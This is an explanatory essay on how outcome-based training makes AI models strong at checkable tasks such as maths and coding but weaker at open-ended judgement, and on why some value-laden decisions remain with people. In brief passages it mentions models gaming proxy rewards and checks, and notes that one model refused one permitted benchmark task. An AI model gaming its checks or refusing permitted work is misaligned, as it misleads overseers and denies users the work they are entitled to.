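# Superhuman AI on Checkable Tasks and the Need for Human Judgement on Value-Laden Decisions

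## Outcome-based training and the gap it is said to leave

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that writes text one fragment at a time by repeatedly picking a likely continuation. In recent years developers have relied heavily on training that rewards a model for reaching the right final answer, especially in mathematics and programming, where a computer can grade the answers. Models have become very strong in those two fields. Many researchers think they have improved much less at open-ended judgement, which means choosing well when nobody can check the choice against an agreed answer in time. Examples include deciding which problem deserves a year of work or whether a policy is wise.

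An example of this strength came on 20 May 2026, when OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved a conjecture made by the mathematician Paul Erdős in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. OpenAI reported that the model found an infinite family of arrangements that beats the grid by a fixed power of n, and that outside mathematicians checked the proof. The Fields medallist Tim Gowers, quoted in Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*, called the solution "a milestone in AI mathematics". Quanta Magazine reports that people substantially improved on the result within weeks, but still counts it as the first historically significant proof from an AI model.

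Models look less impressive when they are not given a conjecture to work on. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the literature of four areas of computing up to the end of 2025 and had them write research proposals. Eleven reviewers then rated a sample of the proposals mixed with papers that human researchers published in 2026, without knowing which were which. The papers' overall ratings averaged 49.5 out of 100, and the proposals' averaged 38.5. The reviewers were especially doubtful that the proposed work would succeed.

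This contrast is rough, because no single model appears on both sides of it and most of the six in *IdeaTaste* were smaller ones. Zhong and colleagues also trace the weakness more to how the models planned to attack a problem than to which problem they picked. But model size probably doesn't explain all of the weakness. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents (programs that let a model plan and act over many steps) running on Claude Opus 4.8, the model that had done best in their trial runs. The agents did all the engineering unaided, but the researchers who had written those papers rejected both of the agents' manuscripts. People had chosen the questions, but the agents lacked the judgement to tell when they had answered them.

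*First Proof* (2026), a test built from research problems whose solutions mathematicians had not yet published, lists three jobs in research: selecting the questions, developing theories for approaching them, and finding and proving the answers. The test covers only the proving, which its organisers consider the most measurable stage. In the unit-distance case, Erdős had selected the question eighty years earlier. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician on the First Proof team, told The Washington Post that a geologist could ask for the average colour of a rock on earth, but that this probably isn't an interesting question. Nobody has a good test for whether a question is interesting. The organisers wrote in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) that they had no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI systems can produce interesting conjectures. *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures*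 (Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar, 2026) attributes the difficulty to the lack of a clear criterion for what makes a conjecture worth pursuing.

### How a language model learns

A language model begins as an enormous set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, whose values mean nothing yet. The first and longest stage of training is pretraining. A program feeds the model text, and at every point the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Formally, it lowers the sum of −log p(next token | preceding text) over all the training text. This text includes Wikipedia articles, news stories, computer programs and much else from the internet, according to a New York Times story in The Indian Express.

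Grammar, facts and habits of argument all help a model predict text, so it learns a good deal of each during pretraining. But pretraining only rewards matching what somebody wrote, so a well-pretrained model will make a mistake when that is the most likely continuation.

Developers usually go on to train the model on worked examples of good replies, so that it answers a request rather than continuing the text with more requests, as it might have before. Reinforcement learning comes next, and it needs a way to score answers but no worked examples to copy. The model receives a prompt x and produces an answer y with some randomness, so a second attempt may differ. A scoring method assigns the answer a reward r(x, y). The training program then changes the parameters to make answers with high rewards more likely and answers with low rewards less likely. Over many prompts, this raises the expected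 reward, E[r(x, y)], which *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) gives as the objective.

One common algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to the same prompt and compares them, as *DéjàQ* (2026) describes. Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right three times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.375, so each right answer is 0.625 above the average and each wrong one is 0.375 below it. Up to a scaling factor, these differences determine how strongly training raises or lowers each answer's probability. Many versions also subtract a penalty, β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), which grows as the model's probabilities (π_θ) move away from those of an earlier reference copy (π_ref). A larger β keeps the model closer to that copy.

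This kind of training is outcome-based when the reward depends only on the final result. It then makes everything in a successful answer more likely, including the intermediate steps, which nobody has graded.

### Where the reward comes from

The loop is the same whatever the subject. Its two best-known versions differ in what supplies r(x, y).

A model might be asked to add up the first 50 odd numbers and put its final answer in a box. A short program then compares the boxed answer with the answer key, 2500, and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. This grading procedure is called a verifier. In mathematics it may be an answer key or a proof checker, and in programming it is typically a set of tests that the code must pass. Reinforcement learning with such a verifier is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The name dates from *Tulu 3* (2024), a project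 in open model training. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes the method as a leading way to improve models at mathematics and code. RLVR suits checkable tasks, which are roughly those that a machine can grade reliably, quickly and cheaply against a standard fixed in advance.

Now take a woman who writes that her father has begun to forget things and refuses to see a doctor, and who asks whether she should tell her brothers. One reply urges her to call them tonight. Another suggests that she talk to her father first, and offers some words to begin with. There is no key. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people read such pairs and mark the reply they prefer. They cannot do this for each of the enormous number of answers that a model produces in training, so developers use the recorded choices to train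 a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would rate an answer. In the usual set-up it gives each reply a score, and the difference between two scores yields a predicted chance that people prefer A to B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. The reward model's scores then replace people's choices as the reward in reinforcement learning.

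RLVR and RLHF are closely related. *Tulu 3* kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) points out that RLVR therefore doesn't require collecting preferences or fitting a model to them. Developers can also combine the two methods, as *Tulu 3* did by applying RLVR to models already trained on preferences. Models therefore don't divide cleanly into those that learned from answer keys and those that learned from people. A single model may have learned algebra mostly from answer keys and tact mostly from human preferences.

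In both cases the reward is a proxy, a measurable substitute for what somebody wants, and a system that optimises hard for it can earn a high reward without producing what they want. Matching the answer key is a proxy for sound mathematics, but a model can reach 2500 by bad reasoning. The reward model's score is a proxy for what raters would say, which is itself a proxy for whether the advice was good. The woman with the forgetful father may not learn whether her advice was good for months.

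In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Terence Tao (2026) argues that mathematicians have long used one or two of their goals, such as solving open problems, as proxies for the rest, including understanding and the training of students. This worked because progress on one goal usually brought progress on the others. An AI tool that produces long, verified proofs that no human understands would break that link. Tao cites Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

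### The claim and its parts

The popular argument about all this runs together three claims that need separate support.

1. AI systems' abilities at checkable tasks have run ahead of their open-ended judgement.
2. Outcome-based training is what causes the difference.
3. People must therefore keep certain decisions for themselves.

The first is a claim about what systems can do. Anthropic makes a version of it about its own model, Claude. In *When AI builds itself*, it reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that "large performance gaps persist" in Claude's choice of goals.

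People often express the same thought with the phrase "jagged intelligence", which Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, coined in a post of 25 July 2024. *Jagged Intelligence*, a mailing-list note on the phrase's history, suggests that he probably had in mind a 2023 paper, co-written by Ethan Mollick, about a "jagged technological frontier". Karpathy complained that some things work extremely well while others fail catastrophically, and that "it’s not always obvious which is which" (quoted in Metz, 2026, *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*). He thought that human abilities, by contrast, rise more or less together from birth to adulthood.

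The phrase is useful, but it is broader than the claim. The Indian Express describes a software engineer who asked several chatbots whether to walk or drive to a repair shop 50 metres away, where he needed to take his car. They told him to walk. This is a clear jagged failure, but the answer is easy to check, so unevenness of this sort does not by itself show a divide between checkable tasks and judgement.

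Karpathy also supports the causal claim, writing that "the more a task/job is verifiable, the more amenable it is to automation". The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* connects this with RLVR, because training can reinforce exactly the behaviour that passes a pass-or-fail check, while writing and consulting have no clean metric to optimise against. This is a natural explanation, but someone could accept that the gap is real and still doubt that outcome-based training has much to do with it. Developers may have put most of their effort into programming because customers pay for it. The internet may hold far more worked solutions than records of wise decisions and how they turned out. Judgement may be harder for any learner under any method. Progress is also easier to see where there is a test to show it, so part of the gap could come from how it is measured.

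The last claim is about what people ought to do, so facts about training can't establish it without a further premise. One possible premise is that whoever judges best should decide, but then the case for human control holds only until a model judges better. Another is that some decisions belong to particular people, however well or badly they judge. In that case the gap hardly matters, because the conclusion would hold even if the first two claims were false.

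### Judging well and being entitled to decide

Those two premises are answers to different questions. The competence question is whether an AI system can judge at least as well as people do. The authority question is who is entitled to make a decision and must answer for it, regardless of who judges best. An AI system can judge as well as people and still not be entitled to decide, or be entitled to decide without judging as well. The two questions are easy to confuse because we often give people authority for their competence, as we do with pilots and surgeons.

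A medical system might give better advice than any surgeon on whether to have a risky operation. Patients who followed it would live longer and would more often be glad of their choice years later. We should then answer yes to the competence question. But hardly anyone would conclude that the system may order the operation for a patient who has heard the advice, understood it and declined, because it is her body and the decision is hers, even if she chooses badly.

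A system can also have the authority to make a decision without having the best judgement about it. For example, two friends who cannot agree on a restaurant might let a chatbot pick and promise to go wherever it sends them. Both know the town better than the chatbot does, but they have given it the choice. Institutions do similar things for better reasons. A city council might vote to let software allocate garden plots, with a right of appeal to an official, even though an experienced clerk would match people to plots more sensibly. The council may care more about speed, or about preventing the clerk from favouring relatives. It has the power to delegate the task and remains answerable for the result.

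Tao draws a related distinction for mathematics. He asks readers to suppose, whether or not they believe it, that AI tools will soon handle a reasonable share of research-level tasks, and then asks what mathematicians want from mathematics. Evidence about the tools cannot answer that question. Kucharski, in *Solving maths won’t solve intelligence*, makes much the same point about knowledge in general: proving or knowing something does not determine what is worth finding out or how to use it, so people have to make those choices. Neither is quite asking the authority question, since a community could agree on its aims and still disagree about who gets to revise them. But a higher test score would not answer any of these questions. Nor would it settle value-laden decisions in general, because they depend on what matters and how much, and would remain open even if every fact were settled.

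The two questions are easily confused in reports from the AI companies. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that "people still set our research priorities" and that people decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a risk assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found no evidence that any of four leading developers relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. Both describe who decides at present, but not why. People may keep these decisions because the models would choose badly, or because the companies think the decisions are people's to make. A company with only the first reason would have grounds to hand the decisions over as its models improved.

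## What makes a task checkable

Checking an answer often takes much less work than finding it. A hard sudoku can take an evening to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute or two by looking for repeats in its rows, columns and boxes. The AI researcher Jason Wei calls this difference the asymmetry of verification in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025).

Checking can also take longer than doing. In Wei's example, it takes a few seconds to propose that people eat only bison and broccoli, and years to find out whether the diet is good for a population. Other tasks take about as much work to check as to do. To check the sum of two 900-digit numbers, you more or less have to add them again. Yang (2026), in *LLM's Verification Problem*, gives the example of extracting one figure from a table in each of a million PDF files, where the checker would have to open each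 file and find the table herself. Yang doubts that a second language model helps much in such cases, because if checking is nearly as hard as doing, it is unclear why anyone should trust the second model more than the first.

### Verifier's law

Wei turns the asymmetry into a prediction that he calls verifier's law. The easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

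1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds at most.
3. Many checks can run at the same time.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution, so there is little noise.
5. The check can rank many solutions to the same problem by how good they are.

These properties matter for training because they let a model learn from many attempts. The fifth, a graded score, is the least common because most tests only show whether an answer is right or wrong, but averaging the results over many examples produces one. The problem of finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side 1 has all five properties. A program can quickly confirm that the hexagons fit, and a smaller outer hexagon is a better answer. Google has used AlphaEvolve, a system that proposes and tests large numbers of candidate solutions, on problems of this sort.

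Wei's law is best read as a strong tendency. He writes that ease of training is "proportional" to verifiability, but he gives no scale for either. His evidence is that most of the benchmarks (standard tests) researchers have proposed for AI were easy to verify, and that AI systems have so far solved them. He also points out that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so the record contains few hard-to-verify tests for comparison. Another important limit is that the law covers only solvable tasks. Checking the prime factors of a thousand-digit number is trivial, but nobody knows a practical way to find them on an ordinary computer.

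People can make a task more checkable by doing some of the work in advance, such as preparing an answer key for a maths problem or a thorough set of tests for code that would be tedious to read through. This preparation takes the same effort however many attempts follow, so it is most worthwhile when a model will practise on the task many times. Sometimes it helps only a little. In Wei's example of naming a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones speeds up the checking, but somebody still has to look up any player who isn't on it.

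*Good Benchmarks* (2026) gives a rough test for whether a task description is precise enough to check answers against. Two experts who read the description should be able to write separate checking programs, and any answer that passes one should pass the other. The guide excludes tasks such as making a game more fun, because grading them would be subjective.

In *Verifiability*, Karpathy applies a similar idea to the history of computing. He argues that around 1980, the best predictor of whether computers would take over a job was whether someone could specify it, meaning write exact rules for it, as with typing or bookkeeping. With AI, a better predictor is whether someone can verify the result. Nobody can write rules that reliably lead to a new proof, but programmers can write a program that checks one, and a model can practise against that program. To practise this way, Karpathy says,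 the model must be able to start again, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each. Wei's list doesn't include the first of these conditions, which excludes many tasks, such as surgery, because a surgeon cannot restart an operation.

*What AI agents change about work* (2026), from the office of California senator Josh Becker, replaces the old division between routine and non-routine work with one between measurable and non-measurable work. Someone still has to build the measure, though, and O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* warns that verification might be harder than training the models.

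### Different ways of being hard to check

People call a task "hard to verify" for different reasons. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates tasks with unclear goals from tasks with clear goals where it is hard to tell whether they have been met. Time or money can remove many of the obstacles to checking the second kind.

Expense is the easiest to deal with. A company could pay people to read all of Yang's million PDF files. More realistically, it could pay them to read a thousand, which would give a good estimate of the model's error rate but leave most of the individual figures unchecked. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build cost into their definition of what people can verify. They number all tasks from 0 to 1 and write the verifiable share as

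m_H = ∫₀¹ 𝟙[c_H(i) < B] di

Here c_H(i) is the cost of checking task i, B is the most that anyone will pay for the check, and the bracket equals 1 if the check is affordable and 0 otherwise. A task can therefore become verifiable because checking gets cheaper or because mistakes become costly enough to justify the expense. Catalini, Hui and Wu also require that an expert can check the task within an acceptable delay.

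Money helps less when results are slow to arrive. A rich backer of the bison-and-broccoli diet could recruit more volunteers, but she would still have to wait ten years to see how it affected their health. She could measure their cholesterol after a month, but cholesterol is only a proxy for health.

A noisy check gives different results for equally good answers. If the errors are independent, averaging n checks divides the typical error by √n, so 100 checks reduce it to a tenth. But averaging cannot remove an error that all the checks share, such as graders' preference for long answers.

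Some decisions happen only once. A firm that merges with a rival can see how the merger turns out, but not how the same years would have gone without it. Waiting longer won't show this, but data on other mergers gives a partial comparison, to the extent that those firms were similar.

A check may also work well on honest answers but fail on answers designed to pass it. A teacher who grades essays by counting references has a fair measure of effort until her pupils find out. She can use better checks, but the pupils can study those too. The same thing can happen in AI training without any intention to cheat.

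Some tasks depend on expert taste. An editor may see at once that a chapter is dull without being able to give a rule for dullness. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) lists two related features of the hardest test questions for AI: experts cannot fully put the relevant knowledge into rules, and the right answer is either contested or takes expert judgement to establish. It matters a lot which of these is the problem. If editors reliably agree about which chapters are dull, the only obstacle is the cost of hiring them, which a developer can pay. If they keep disagreeing however long they talk, a larger panel will give a more precise average of their opinions but won't show who is right.

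At this point the trouble is the lack of any agreed standard, which neither money nor time supplies. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives a mathematical version of the distinction. Let H(Y) be the uncertainty about the target answer before anyone sees the request, and I(X;Y) the part of it that the request X removes. No model, however large, can then be more reliable than

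R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y), where 1 − R* = δ_r + δ_u

The resolvable gap, δ_r, comes from missing information. Further tests can close it for a medical diagnosis, as can a clearer specification for a program. The subjective gap, δ_u, remains because the answer depends on tastes that have no fixed value, as in creative writing or open-ended advice. Suppose the uncertainty is 10 bits, the request removes 7 of them, and further facts would remove another 2. The ceiling is then 0.7, and better information can raise it to at most 0.9.

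This is a useful distinction, but Majumdar's ceiling applies to how well a model can match a target answer, which differs somewhat from how well anyone can grade the model's answer. For code, he treats all programs that pass the same tests as equivalent. A reader could similarly accept many different poems as good, and then it matters less that nobody could have predicted which one a poet would write. A task can also have no gap and still be laborious to check, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, which fully determine their sum.

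Sometimes a task looks uncheckable only because the attempts are so poor. The LessWrong post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes asking 12 models, spanning three years of progress, to reproduce the same piece of research. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that a checker would have had nothing to grade, and someone trying to build one then might have concluded that the task was uncheckable.

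### Whether checking is generally easier

Checking a sudoku solution is easier than finding one, but checking may not be easier than solving in general. The main reason is that a checker has to handle every answer anyone might submit, including ones chosen to fool it, while a solver needs to find only one good answer.

It can be easy to produce something with a certain property even when no general method can check for that property. For example, it is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, such as one that prints "hello" and ends. But it follows from Alan Turing's work of 1936 that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will stop or run forever.

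A defender of easy checking can reply that customers don't have to accept arbitrary programs. They can send back any program that doesn't obviously stop, or ask for a proof that it does. The same approach works for numbers. It takes some effort to tell whether 8,051 is the product of two primes, but much less if the person who chose it also provides 83 and 97. For numbers with many hundreds of digits, nobody knows a practical way to check this without the factors, but a laptop can do it quickly with them.

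This reply works when the solver can supply evidence that is easy to check, but for some claims such evidence is very hard to supply. A programmer can prove that some code has a security hole by breaking in, but proving that it has none requires ruling out every possible attack, and an adversary needs to hide only one hole. Fixing each hole as it turns up doesn't establish that none are left. Even the hexagon problem has this difficulty. It is easy to check that one arrangement is smaller than another, but confirming that it is the smallest requires ruling out all the arrangements that nobody has tried.

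A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, another LessWrong post, found it funny that so many smart people disagree about whether questions usually have easily verifiable answers. Everyday experience is a poor guide to this because people prefer to delegate work they can check, and they don't notice the bad work that gets past them. *How can we tell good AI from bad?*, a column in The Straits Times, argues that AI is most troubling where it is hard to know whether a system has done a good job and the consequences of a bad job are serious. It adds that more challenging tasks are often harder to evaluate, which would make the problem worse as AI systems take on more difficult work.

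The objection refutes the general rule but not verifier's law, which is a prediction only about tasks that are easy to check. Still, the objection suggests that there may be fewer of these tasks than the sudoku example implies.

### Six tasks in order

Some familiar tasks can be put in a rough order by how checkable they are, though these obstacles don't form a single scale, since a check can be fast but noisy or slow but exact.

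A formal proof is the most checkable. Every step is in a language that a proof assistant such as Lean can process, and the assistant accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules. The check is fast, uses few resources and has almost no noise, although it usually gives only a pass or a fail. People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant, because the assistant will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. A proof in ordinary prose is less checkable because experts have to read it.

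Tests can often grade a software feature in seconds or minutes, but somebody has to write tests that match the request. *SpecGuard* (2026) examined 349 tasks with disputed tests from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models try to fix reported problems in real software. In 51 of them, or 15 per cent, the disputed test required behaviour that the task description didn't determine. The share across the whole benchmark is probably lower, since these tests were already in dispute.

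Tests can also fail outright. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that reviewers rejected as broken roughly a third of the hardest candidate tasks, which came from more than 30 benchmarks. In four of the tasks they reviewed, the checker waited for simulated events that never happened, so every attempt ran out of time. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examined 125 tasks that no ordinary AI agent had passed honestly, and 47 of them needed repair, exclusion or an "unresolved" label. Tasks that nobody passes are more likely to be broken, so neither figure is a fair estimate for ordinary tasks. But even people who write tests for a living often get them wrong. Tests also tend to miss security holes, and they rarely measure whether another programmer could understand the code next year.

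A physics derivation is about as checkable as a software feature if somebody already knows the result, and less so otherwise. The standard formula for the time that a pendulum of length L takes to swing back and forth is T = 2π√(L/g), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A physicist without an answer key can check that the units come out as seconds, but this wouldn't reveal a missing factor of 2. A computer simulation would reveal that error, and would also show that the formula only holds for small swings, because a pendulum released from the horizontal takes about 18 per cent longer. Whether the approximation is acceptable depends on what the formula is for. In a long and original derivation, it may take a specialist to notice an approximation.

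A carefully worded five-year forecast can have a clear standard, but its score takes five years to arrive and is a very noisy measure of the forecast's quality. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 70 per cent chance. A common score is the squared error, where lower is better. It is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. If the event happens, someone who said 99 per cent would score better, even if 70 per cent was the right estimate. Scores over hundreds of forecasts are much more informative. Developers can avoid the wait by using old questions whose outcomes the model hasn't already seen.

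A physics theory has no fixed date by which an experiment will test it. Peter Higgs and others proposed the mechanism behind the Higgs boson in 1964, and in 2012 physicists at CERN announced that they had found the particle, using a collider that had cost billions. Until an experiment is possible, physicists can check a theory's mathematics and compare it with existing data, but rival theories may do equally well on both. Physicists then have to rely partly on taste to decide which to pursue. This makes a theory harder to check than a large batch of forecasts, though it may be easier to check than a single forecast, because a good experiment gives a much clearer answer than one event does.

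A criminal sentence is the least checkable of the six. A clerk can confirm that the judge stayed within the legal limits and gave credit for time already spent in custody. Years later, officials can see whether the offender committed another crime, but not what he would have done after a shorter sentence. The decision is also value-laden, because people who agreed about all the effects of a sentence could still disagree about how much punishment he deserves and how much mercy to show. A developer could use past sentences as an answer key and have a program grade new ones instantly, but the grades would measure agreement with past judges, including those who were wrong.

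## How large the gap is and how it is measured

No single figure measures the gap between AI performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended judgement. A mathematics test counts solved problems, a study of research proposals averages reviewers' ratings, and nobody has a way to convert one score into the other. Researchers can still compare models with skilled people on each kind of task and track how quickly the difference between them changes.

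### Mathematics, coding and physics

The clearest gains are in mathematics. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs FrontierMath, a set of hard problems with answers that a program can check. When the hardest tier launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish between strong models. The scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch AI had meanwhile dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. The errors may have lowered the first score, but a strong model could have failed every faulty problem and still scored far above 5 per cent.

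Open problems are a harder test than benchmark problems, whose writers already know the answers. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, the model solved 90 of the top 500 open problems, along with many others, using an average of three hours of computing per question.

Many of the manuscripts include formal proofs in Lean. OpenAI has warned that the results without them could contain errors, The Next Web reported. The same caution applies to OpenAI's September claim about this model's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. When a company announces that its own model has proved something, the announcement is weak evidence until other mathematicians have checked the proof.

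In late November, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, and that Anthropic had then used Claude to cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A passing mention in a newsletter is weak evidence for such a major claim. But if Lean accepts the proof, mathematicians need to check only the statement of the theorem and its definitions.

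In coding, the best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's original chart showed this length doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In May 2026 METR put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours.

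METR has also found that the maintainers of software projects, who decide which changes to accept, would not merge many of the AI-written changes that pass automated tests. A test score therefore overstates how much usable code a model produces. This finding doesn't show that models program worse than people do, since maintainers send back plenty of work by people too.

Physics includes both checkable tasks and tasks that need judgement. The CritPt benchmark sets research-level problems with answers that a program can grade, so it measures derivation, which is working out what follows from accepted theory. Experimental work also requires someone to decide which effect to look for and whether to believe a strange reading. In 2011 physicists in Italy measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. They had good theoretical reasons to doubt the result but could not locate the fault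 from theory, and they took months to trace much of the error to a badly connected cable. A model could score full marks on derivations without being good at this kind of experimental work.

### Research that people have to grade

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues' agents did all the engineering but wrote two papers that the original researchers rejected. The team repeated one of the two tests with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and got similar results. Two papers are far too few to give a failure rate, and researchers may be hard to please when the question is their own, but poor programming can't explain the rejections.

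METR has since added judgement to its own tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's results for public models on work relevant to AI research. In one task, as Newsroom America reports, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This result is harder to interpret because measuring how well someone scores arguments requires a standard, and if that standard is what philosophers think, people start with an advantage.

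A year earlier, METR rated the models' test designs "clearly below the bar", but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach "borderline above the bar". The newer rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can pass the bar without being useful. Either way, the best models are still weak at this task but have improved a lot in a year.

Zhong and colleagues, whose reviewers rated AI research proposals below human papers, also measured, without reviewers, how closely more than 90,000 proposals matched what researchers in the same areas went on to publish in 2026. Models reached about 26 per cent of the human level at matching the literature that researchers cited and 18 per cent at matching their ideas. As a group, the proposals cited as wide a range of work as the human papers and took up similar tasks and methods, but they rarely arrived at the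 same concrete plans.

This method is easy to run on thousands of proposals, but it measures prediction as much as taste. A brilliant proposal would score badly if nobody else thought of it or if the field wrongly ignored it, while a dull one that follows the fashion could do well. The reviewers' ratings are consistent with the matching scores, which makes it less likely that the models scored badly only because their ideas were ahead of the field.

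Agents do better when they only have to propose a small experiment. In *rTaste*, a model proposed five inexpensive experiments, forecast whether each would meet a threshold set in advance, and ranked them before any had run. By Kanke's standard, about three in five experiments from the four larger models were good, compared with about one in five from the two smaller models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol produced most of the experiments that were not obvious and also went beyond the paper they started from. On average, a team of agents did no better than a single agent running on the same model. Three language models audited the results, so it is unclear how far experienced researchers would agree with those audits.

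In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". By this it meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, working under human direction while people set the priorities. A manager who gives an intern a well-defined task has already done much of the judging. Even so, Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed a person to step in.

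OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, in an update subtitled "The jagged frontier", estimates the success rate of agents working on their own. Between March and October, it rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one.

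The lowest success rate that OpenAI singles out, 25 per cent, is for writing the code that runs finished models for users. This doesn't fit a simple contrast between coding and judgement. Such code has to be fast and reliable under heavy use, which ordinary tests may capture poorly. The work may also just be difficult, so a low success rate on real work doesn't by itself show a lack of judgement.

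### Choosing experiments with and without a score

Mowshowitz's October newsletter sums up one set of results as "AIs are good at the type of research taste we can measure". The most careful measurement of this kind of taste is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which divides research taste into picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. The test fixes the problem and measures the other two skills.

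Each of the eight tasks is an AI research problem, such as choosing the data to train a model on. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single powerful chip and reports the results. The first model then decides what to try next, and the two repeat this until they have used 40 hours of the chip's time. Because Opus 4.8 writes the code for every model tested, a model gains little from being better at coding.

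Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, many with recent experience at leading AI companies and universities, and gave them the same programmer and the same budget. At least two attempted each task, and the better attempt became the standard. The main measure compares how much computing each side needs:

multiplier = C_expert(s) / C_model(s)

Here s is the lower of the two final scores, and C is the computing time each side took to reach it. Suppose the expert ends with a score of 80 after the full 40 hours, and the model passes 80 after 20 hours and goes on to 90. The multiplier is 40/20 = 2, so the model needed half the computing time to match the expert. Jaffe and Sherburn take the geometric mean of these ratios over repeated runs and then over tasks.

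Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results varied enormously between tasks, and Opus 5.5 refused to attempt one of the eight. But the whole interval is above 1, and the comparison is with the best expert on each task rather than a typical one. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for an expert. The best model appears to be better than professionals at designing and interpreting experiments of this kind.

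The speed of improvement depends on the measure. Since December 2025 the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results, relative to the expert's, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. Both can be true because a model can reach the expert's final score much sooner each year without getting much further beyond it. The first trend matters more for the cost of research, and the second for the quality of its results.

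The tasks were deliberately easy to check. Scoring usually took under ten minutes and had little noise, and the models could see each attempt's score on practice data. Researchers seldom get such good feedback. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore made versions of four tasks that hid the scoring method, the practice data and the scores, so that a model had to build its own measure of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057.

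This is the closest anyone has come to a controlled test of the gap, since the problems stayed the same and only the feedback changed. But four tasks are too few for either fall to be statistically significant. The experts also never attempted the versions without scores, and their performance might have fallen just as much. In that case the fall would reflect the difficulty anyone has working without feedback, and models would be no further behind people than before.

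Jaffe and Sherburn also used another model to sort 540 of the submissions by how much was new. None contained a component that did not already exist in the literature, and a search through about 1,600 experiments from the best runs found none either. The experts' submissions contained no inventions either: 72 per cent combined existing components, 20 per cent tuned a known recipe and 8 per cent changed a component. These results therefore do not show that models only recombine what they have read, since forty hours on one chip may be too little to invent anything.

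The models had a weakness in judging evidence. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same training run, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake luck for progress. This is surprising, because a good statistics course would cover the practice and the model must have read about it thousands of times.

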